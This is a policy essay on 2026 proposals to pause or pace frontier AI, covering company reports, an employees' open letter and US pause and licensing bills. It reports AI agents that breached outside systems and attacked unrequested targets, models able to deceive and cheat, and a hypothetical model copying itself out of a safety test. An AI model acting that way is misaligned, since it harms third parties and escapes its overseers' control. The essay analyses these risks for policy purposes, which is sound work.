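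The monitoring would stay that narrow only if the research restrictions worked. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, inspectors would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips at the same rate to keep the same control over what people could build. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued, that nobody knows whether governments could monitor them, and that it would be morally undesirable to try. Hodak's warning is therefore much more accurate about a long ban that fails to stop this research than about how a ban would start.

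Scher and colleagues also argue that continuing on the current course is the greater threat to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor would see a definite loss of liberty to guard against a dictator who may never appear.

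The treaty's surveillance would be weakest against the United States and China, where it matters most. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the approval of the coalition's executive council, which at first would consist of those two countries, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, the draft provides for both countries to use their own spies and satellites and offers asylum to whistleblowers. But a government could probably hide a secret project from its rival more easily than an individual could hide a rack of chips from the government.

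A conditional pause has the same enforcement problems as a ban. Once its conditions are met, somebody has to enforce the halt, and they need to know where the chips are at that point. A government that wanted the option of pausing would therefore have to start tracking large data centres while development continued.

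## Why AI companies asked to slow down in 2026

By the summer of 2026, some AI companies were asking for the option to pause. AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and people inside the companies worried that recursive self-improvement would happen faster than anyone could check the results. Most of the companies asked for less than a halt, though press reports sometimes called it one.

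### Anthropic's report in June

In early June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that by May the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's own software, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly exaggerated the gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let people produce about four times as much as they could without it, and the company thought even that was somewhat high.

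In one experiment, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. Humans still chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. But if AI can speed up safety research even a fraction as much, a year without stronger models would improve safety more now than it would have in 2023.

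Anthropic had weaker evidence that AI could decide what to research, which it would need to do to build its successor unaided. The company took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So the models were good at noticing mistakes but not yet ready to direct research themselves, and Anthropic agreed that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and might never arrive.

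Anthropic thought people should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier, and promised to help build the systems that would make a pause credible. Developers would need to verify that their rivals had really stopped and that nobody was secretly using the pause to jump ahead. With such systems in place, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause, provided that the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) incorrectly reported that the company was urging "an industrywide pause".

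Anthropic's offer to pause depends on a condition that is very hard to meet, because several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to agree to stop on the same terms. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but it did not propose any of these. It thought a company could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change who was ahead. This is consistent with its decision four months earlier to drop its general promise to stop by itself.

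### What OpenAI paused in July

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached outside companies' systems during testing. Accounts differ on what it paused afterwards and for how long. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought OpenAI might have to stop and fix severe problems with its models' behaviour. Mowshowitz added that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said on a podcast that the company had at least partly done so. By 19 August Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the whole frontier looked "sort of paused". Siegler compared the previous few weeks to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had not formally agreed to do either.

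A partial halt could take many forms. A company might stop testing one model while it trained another, or move only some of its staff to safety work. OpenAI's halt may be the closest any leading company has come to pausing because of something its own models did. But people disagree about its scope and length, so they can't learn much from it about whether companies will stop when a test goes badly.

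### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter. "Pacing the Frontier" said that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of progress accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It said that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone. The employees asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated.

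*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the letter's signatory list, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signers were anonymous. A day later there were 1,224 signers. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz found only one conspicuous absence, SpaceX, which by then owned Elon Musk's xAI.

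About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. These are rough estimates based on LinkedIn figures for the size of each workforce. Many employees at these companies do not work on research, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. The letter is therefore good evidence of what many leading researchers thought, but weak evidence of what the staff as a whole thought.

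Supporters said they were calling for preparations to slow down, not for a slowdown or a pause, so someone who thought it far too early to act could still sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Supporters also preferred the word "pacing" to "pausing" because it suggests controlling speed instead of stopping.

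The choice of word let people with very different aims sign the same text. One OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, looked forward to a galaxy full of artificial superintelligences and opposed stopping. Another, Micah Carroll, thought countries might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Karnofsky had hoped for this kind of coalition in 2023, when he argued that people who disagreed about the risk could still agree on when to stop. The 2026 signers agreed on less, since the letter contains no conditions.

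Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was glad that the letter existed but called "pace" a weasel word. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that version, but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signatories. He was probably right. The drawback of the letter's wording was that an official in Washington who read it would learn that the people building AI were frightened, but not what limits they would accept.

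Mowshowitz thought it premature, at least before the July incident, to force the whole industry to slow down. But he wanted governments to make any laboratory that failed its safety requirements pause frontier training until it could pass them. This conditional pause would apply to one company at a time.

The signers had several reasons to go to the government instead of agreeing among themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everybody slowed down. A binding agreement would solve this, but competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law. Geoff Penington, another signer from OpenAI, named antitrust as an obstacle. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, thought the public should decide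 democratically how fast AI advances, and that it could not do so until companies disclosed more about their training and internal use of AI.

### A plan to wait until 2040

In the same month the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a much more ambitious proposal that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had estimated how likely people were to follow each of several broad plans, ranging from more careful to more reckless. Mowshowitz reports that when "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Kokotajlo updated his estimates and became substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely. Kokotajlo stressed that the numbers were only guesses, but they are still a useful sign of how much the letter surprised someone who had spent years thinking about such plans.

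The invented scale used earlier for the value of a pause counts each year of delay as a loss of 1 and each percentage point off the chance of catastrophe as a gain of 2. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, waiting until 2040 is a loss of 12, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than six percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 50% may find such a reduction easy to believe, but someone who puts it at 5% can't support the delay on these numbers, because removing the whole risk would gain only 10.

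A slowdown that only uses up a company's lead is a far smaller request. In what people in the debate call "burning the lead," a developer six months ahead spends those six months on safety and lets its rivals catch up. Mowshowitz expected companies to do some of this but seldom to burn the whole lead. If so, the delay would probably last weeks or months unless governments required more, so a plan that needs 12 years can't rely on voluntary slowdowns.

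### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he said the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. He accused them of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

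By then Pachocki had gone further than the letter he signed. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which he doubted that any laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards. This condition suggests when a slowdown could end, though no such standards existed yet.

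Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that dealing with AI's risks required "even more prudence", and said, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The July incident had also convinced him that a similar but more capable group of AI agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

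He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks. They would need government support for some of this.
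3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. He compared studying the alignment of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could study how such behaviour arises. He thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

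This is a claim about how much safety a year of delay adds, which mattered more than almost anything else in Gan's calculations. Amodei argues reasonably that the figure has gone up, and Anthropic's experiment with the 800 hours of safety research supports him. But his reasoning could also justify postponing a slowdown again in 2027, when the models will be even more informative, if he didn't fear that they could be too dangerous by then. Someone who doesn't share that fear could accept everything he writes about learning from better models and still decide to carry on developing them.

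"Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", Amodei wrote. Companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Pacing becomes harder to distinguish from pausing when the evaluators refuse to confirm this. The company can carry on anyway, which makes the check ineffective, or hold back its next model until the evaluators are satisfied, which is a conditional pause on that part of its work.

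### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed

Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei's assessment, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. This was a bigger change for Musk, whose company had been missing from the July letter. Both men were agreeing to slow down alongside their rivals, and their public support did not oblige either of them to act first.

In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed a body that would test frontier models across the industry. Siegler notes that other AI leaders endorsed the idea. Such a body could delay a model that failed its tests, but it would not necessarily limit how fast companies built new ones, so support for Hassabis's plan does not imply support for Amodei's.

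President Trump was unsympathetic and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. His reaction mattered because every version of the companies' request needed his government's cooperation, either to permit an agreement between competitors or to negotiate with China. One reader of Mowshowitz's post had already doubted in July that the US would give international bodies control over a technology with military uses. The reader recalled that physicists who signed letters against nuclear weapons had little influence, despite having built them.

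### Did any company slow down?

For most of the autumn, the evidence suggested that AI companies were not slowing down. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as in the previous year. Anthropic would have had to halve its speed to return to its 2025 pace, which few people considered slow.

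On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) specifies that the delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company might lengthen this wait over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

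Neither step comes close to undoing the acceleration. Suppose Anthropic stopped all its work on stronger models for six weeks in every year, and otherwise kept up its doubled pace. It would still advance

2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.8

times as fast as it did in 2025. The actual delay applies to one stage of one model, so the effect is probably smaller.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the 14-day wait was almost too short to be worth discussing. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. He now thought 85 was more accurate, and still advised, "You need to stop the car!" He assumes, optimistically in his view, that after self-improvement takes off, there would be six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level of ability.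 Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's proposed law would get much closer. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, he wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations. Both totals are upper limits, because during each wait a company could keep using its previous model to improve the next one. Even if the wait delayed nothing, it would have some value, since safety researchers could use the new model before capability researchers did.

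One company had delayed one model and adopted a short experimental wait by the end of November, about eleven weeks after its chief executive, Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. This was more than the 2023 letter achieved, but a very small part of what Amodei thought the danger required. He could reply that he never expected one company to do the rest.

### If China keeps going

In its June report, Anthropic raised the most common objection to a slowdown, which is that it could let the least cautious developers catch up and leave everyone less safe. In the US debate, this objection is usually about China. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if American companies stopped.

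The size of the American lead limits how long the United States can slow down alone. Suppose the leading American company is 12 months from a dangerous model and a Chinese rival is 18 months from one. The American company can take less than six extra months for safety and still get there first. If it takes an extra year, the rival gets there six months before it. The result is the same whether the company pauses for a year or works at half speed. So Amodei's extra year or two requires either a longer lead or a slowdown in China too.

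In his November essay, Amodei supports export controls on chips to preserve the American lead, but he also supports safety talks with China and welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. The two aims conflict, because a government that thinks a rival wants to keep it in second place will be reluctant to let that rival's inspectors in. Critics on the Chinese side called the July letter a "Cold War tactic", which is understandable when a leading signer also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

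Verification would be difficult even with good will on both sides. Anthropic thinks training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and notes that the regimes for checking arms treaties took decades to build. Scher and colleagues think the largest data centres are hard to hide. Both can be right, because a satellite can find a building without showing what the chips inside are doing, and the same chips can serve customers one week and train a new model the next.

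Still, the objection applies only to slowing down alone for longer than the lead lasts, so it doesn't count against the July letter, whose signers asked for tools that several countries could use together. It also depends on Chinese developers keeping their present speed, but some of that speed may come from copying American advances, which would arrive more slowly too. Being first is an advantage only if the winner can control what it has built, and Carroll feared that no country would win a race to the bottom.

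People who worry about China also have reason to want verification work to start early, because without verification the United States could only stop alone.

### What the companies stand to gain

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his September essay, and critics usually cite the offering as an example of why companies might want a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei believes what he writes. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, had just had two profitable quarters and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. He writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

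A coordinated slowdown could benefit the leader. In Siegler's yellow-flag analogy, nobody may overtake, which helps the driver in front. Rules that require every company to do the testing Anthropic already does would burden its rivals more than Anthropic. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would gain time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant to reassure companies that might refuse, but he also concedes much of the critics' case.

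Investors did not seem to mind the November steps. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, on the day Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period, according to Parekh. If shareholders had expected the slowdown to cost much, the price should have fallen, so it is hard to call the steps a sacrifice. Shareholders may have thought that the steps were too small to matter, or that a careful reputation would help sales, but one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

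Coxon is the best counterexample. He left two months before he would have received his first shares in Anthropic. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). The 267 people who signed the July letter anonymously got no public credit for it. Hundreds of signers worked at OpenAI and Google, which would gain less than Anthropic from a pause while Anthropic was ahead. Many of them may own shares in their employers, so they may have had some financial motive, but a scheme to protect Anthropic's lead is a poor explanation for their support.

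The AI companies' commercial motive doesn't show that their warnings are false. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. The motive is a better reason to distrust the companies' proposed remedies than their account of the risks, and Karpf's criticism is most useful where he examines those remedies in detail.

Karpf is especially sceptical of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises jobs for beginners at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator with the same skills working in the same building for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. If Anthropic's investors pay the evaluators competitive salaries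 instead, they will be paying for their own inspection. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

This seems right about evaluators whom a company invites in and can send away, but it is less fair to Amodei's whole plan, because he also asked governments to require the same access at other frontier companies. Publicly funding evaluators and barring them for some years from jobs at the companies they inspect would address much of the worry about pay. Karpf would prefer the government to write the rules without industry influence. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

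Companies could answer doubts about their motives by supporting limits that would work against their own interests. For example, Anthropic could back a rule requiring the leading company to stop first, or let a public body decide when its next training run begins.

### Human choices and AI out of control

A third group of critics accepts that the warnings are sincere but thinks the companies have misread the July incident. People chose to build the models and decided how much access to give them during testing and how closely to watch them. These critics conclude that OpenAI needed better precautions, but that a preventable mistake at one company is no reason to think that AI is escaping human control or that everyone else should slow down.

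The first half of this is hard to deny, since nobody was hurt and Amodei himself calls the economic damage minimal. But he points out that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Even if human carelessness gave them the opportunity, what they did with it still matters. He adds that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which makes it harder to blame one company's carelessness.

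Whether people or models were at fault may matter less for pacing than both sides assume. Pacing is meant to give people time to make better choices, so an accident caused by haste would be a reason for it. Human error counts against an industry-wide slowdown mainly if a simpler measure would have prevented the error. A law requiring companies to isolate the systems on which they test dangerous abilities would be much cheaper than slowing everything down, and companies should isolate those systems regardless. The critics would have a strong case if incidents then became rare, and Amodei would have one if agents kept finding ways out of well-built test systems.

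His forecast can also be checked. He estimated that a more capable group of agents might take over the internet in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027. But if no such attack occurs, it will be hard to tell whether he was wrong or the precautions worked, unless evaluators measure what the models could have done.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects from the opposite side that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. He has a point, because the belief that careful people can control AI needs evidence just as much as the belief that they can't, and the incidents so far involved models much weaker than the ones that worry Amodei.

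### Why someone in a hurry might want pacing

The writer Venkatesh Rao argues that even accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, should favour pacing.

Pacing AI development could make sense even for somebody who cares only about getting advanced AI soon. Suppose that at full speed there is a 30% chance of a disaster bad enough for governments to ban frontier development for ten years. The expected delay is three years. Now suppose that pacing delays AI by one year and cuts the chance of such a disaster to 10%. The expected delay is then one year from pacing plus one from the remaining risk of a ban, or two years in total. With these invented figures, pacing is faster as long as it lowers the chance of a ban by more than ten percentage points.

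An accelerationist could object that pacing might become permanent. Once governments can slow AI down, they may keep finding reasons to do so, and the one year in the calculation could become five. Viemccoy, who signed the July letter, made a promise to accelerationist followers to fight against pausing forever and against "endless unachievable gates to proceed". People who want AI quickly therefore have more reason than most to help write the conditions for ending a slowdown.

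## Pause and approval bills in the US Congress

The US government has already halted the use of two AI models, with no published rule for when such a halt should start or end. In the six months after that, members of Congress proposed several ways to write one.

### The June order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week but had given very few people access to Mythos, the stronger version, because it feared hackers would misuse it. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that both were offline by that evening.

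According to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, the department used its power over exports by sending an "is-informed" letter, notifying one company that it needs an export licence for a particular item. The department can send one without first writing a general rule. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order could apply to people in San Francisco, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the company said it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying.

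Mills reports that the letter came after researchers discovered that people could get around the models' safety guardrails. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the weaknesses, which had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and complained that it did not specify the security concerns. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

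Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after reviewing the security concerns and working with the company. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The condition for lifting the controls was therefore that officials were satisfied, which gives the next company in this position little idea of what it would have to do to have them lifted.

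For less than three weeks, the order stopped people from using two finished models, but it did not stop development. Anthropic could still train the models' successors, although its foreign researchers could not use the company's best models to help.

Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government vet their strongest models for up to a month before release. His executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's later actions amount to a licensing system anyway. The framework was still unpublished in October, so even the list of models it covered was uncertain, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*. The bills in Congress would therefore mainly put existing government control over releases into law,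 where developers and courts could read it.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

In August Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wrote to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asking them to pause. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He based his argument on the companies' admissions that they might be unable to control what they were building.

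The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence in two ways, and a system that met either definition would be illegal to develop or deploy:

- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or somebody could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

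The ban also covers "precursor" traits, which are dangerous abilities that a system might have well before it was superintelligent. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, gives the example of subverting a shutdown command. Sanders and Casar also mention unauthorised cyberattacks. They would have a new cabinet-level agency supervise the removal of such abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

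All advanced AI development would pause until that agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke or evaded the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

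The libertarian magazine Reason objected in the headline of a November article that the ban would criminalise today's AI. The first definition strongly supports this objection, because it covers AI that matches people on a broad range of tasks. That is a much lower bar than the one in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which is outperforming everyone at nearly everything. On the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Anyone who agreed with him would have had good reason to think the ban would cover Astra.

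A supporter could reply that a definition met only by AI far beyond every human would take effect too late, which is why Scher and colleagues wanted a low limit on training. But their limit is a number of arithmetic operations, which an engineer can calculate before training starts. A law that sends people to prison should make it similarly clear to them whether they are about to break it.

Another difficulty is that the pause could last for years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau's main rules on mortgage lending took effect in January 2014. If an AI agency took as long, the pause would last three and a half years. On the invented scale used earlier, a pause that long loses 3.5 and gains 2 for each percentage point it takes off the chance of catastrophe, so it is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than 1.75 points. People who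 think AI very dangerous would therefore still accept it. They might be less happy about how it ends, because the agency could finish its rules before anybody had made the models safer.

Critics also worry about Chinese developers, whom an American law would not stop. The sponsors would respond by making it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. That is a reasonable long-term aim, but the pause would bind American companies immediately, while a treaty might take years. In November, according to Reason, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

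### Three bills to regulate frontier AI

By early December, members of Congress had also put forward three bills that would let AI development continue under supervision. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three share a basic structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

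**The FRONTIER Act** is the oldest of these bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July with four cosponsors from both parties. It took seven weeks to develop from a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a review of the bill on the forum LessWrong, describes that speed as impressive.

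Under the July text, the regulator would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers' work. Every very large frontier developer would have to retain one and give it access to unredacted records at any time. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a verifier that found a model to pose an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who would consider an emergency order. Such an order could suspend or restrict the developer's training as well as its releases.

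Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. The new version contains no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides state law. The loss of the override may have cost the bill some support, since Scott Peters, one of the July cosponsors, had praised the original for replacing a patchwork of state standards with uniform ones, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

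**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced on 3 December, would create a full licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verifiers would test it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Schiff had supported independent monitors inside AI companies since at least September, when he argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress had failed to regulate social media and must not fail again.

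**The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before anyone deployed it, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

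It is also the first of these bills to deal directly with pacing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could require a company to set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

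The table compares how the bills would work. The details of FRONTIER's emergency order come from the July text.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What starts a halt** | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Nothing has to happen: release is forbidden until approval | Failure to meet a safety standard, or a serious and immediate danger |
| **Who decides** | The Commerce Secretary, after a private verifier's referral | The federal regulator, using private verifiers' tests | The Commerce Secretary, using government evaluators' tests |
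| **What the developer must show** | That its precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level | That the model deserves approval | That the model meets the government's standards |
| **How the halt ends** | The Secretary lifts the order | The regulator approves the model | The model meets the standards, or the Secretary lifts an emergency order |

### When a model fails the test

Suppose a laboratory's newly trained model copies itself onto outside computers during a government safety test and keeps running there. The test was meant to catch this behavior, though nobody is hurt and no disaster is imminent.

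Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the laboratory could not lawfully have trained the model during the initial pause. Once the agency was running, the consequences would depend on how officials classified the model. If they decided it only had a dangerous ability, they would supervise the removal of that ability. If they decided it was superintelligence, they would supervise its destruction, and the people who built it could go to prison. The test result alone could not settle the classification, because a model can be good at copying itself and bad at most other things.

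FRONTIER would probably let the laboratory continue. The verifier would see the result and could criticise the company's precautions, but would have to refer the case to the Secretary only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then halt training, which is more than the June order did. The bill would give the government a lot of information about ordinary failures and a strong power to act in extreme cases, but fairly little power in cases between the two.

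Under MONITOR, the laboratory could not release the model until it had approval, but it might keep using the model internally to write code and design its successor. That is a serious gap if the model can copy itself onto other computers, because it can then escape before it is released.

The SAFE AI Act would close most of that gap. The evaluators would test the model before the laboratory's own staff used it, and the Secretary could block it until it met the standard. If the model posed an immediate danger, the Secretary could also issue an emergency order. The laboratory could still train another model, unless CAISI had already limited its growth.

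The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a conditional pause. Development continues by default, but a failed test can halt it, and the halt can be lifted once a test is passed. MONITOR has a clearer exit condition than FRONTIER but puts the burden of proof on developers from the start, at least for releases. FRONTIER's emergency order can stop training directly, but only if someone judges that a catastrophe is imminent, and the developer then has no fixed standard to meet before resuming.

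Even the SAFE AI Act would not pause anything automatically. CAISI could add an automatic pause by ruling, for instance, that a company whose model fails the self-copying test must keep its training runs at their current size until the model passes. The draft seems to give CAISI enough power over growth to make such a rule, but CAISI might not use it that way.

### Should one agency have this power?

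**The agency will make mistakes.** The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* points out that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call an advanced model safe. The article supports private verifiers partly on the grounds that they would draw money and talent into the science of testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes an OpenAI plan for depending on evaluation methods that do not exist yet.

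Poor tests would produce false alarms. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The test would correctly stop 4.5% of all models and wrongly stop 9.5%, so about two thirds of halts would be mistakes.

Wrongly halting a safe model does far less harm than failing to stop a catastrophic one. On the invented scale, a wrongful six-month halt lowers the score by 0.5, while abandoning a model that would have caused a catastrophe raises it by 100, from −100 to 0. Even a test this poor would be worthwhile if more than about one model in 1,800 were dangerous. Anyone who thinks catastrophic models are rarer than that should oppose the halts. Others have better reason to complain about slow corrections than about false alarms, since a mistake that takes five years to correct lowers the score ten times as much as one that takes six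 months.

**A government could use the power to halt models against companies it dislikes.** This is easy to imagine after the June order, because officials gave Anthropic no specific reason in the letter and one of them later complained about the company's attitude. Favouritism is an equal danger, since an official could also decline to halt a model made by a friend of the president.

Supporters can answer that the government already has this power and that a law would restrain it, but that holds only if the law contains real restraints. All three bills rely on the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will and whose staff issued the June order. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process and want the emergency authority to be "targeted" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Published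 standards would help more, because a company could then show a judge that its model had passed, or that a rival's had failed and nobody had acted.

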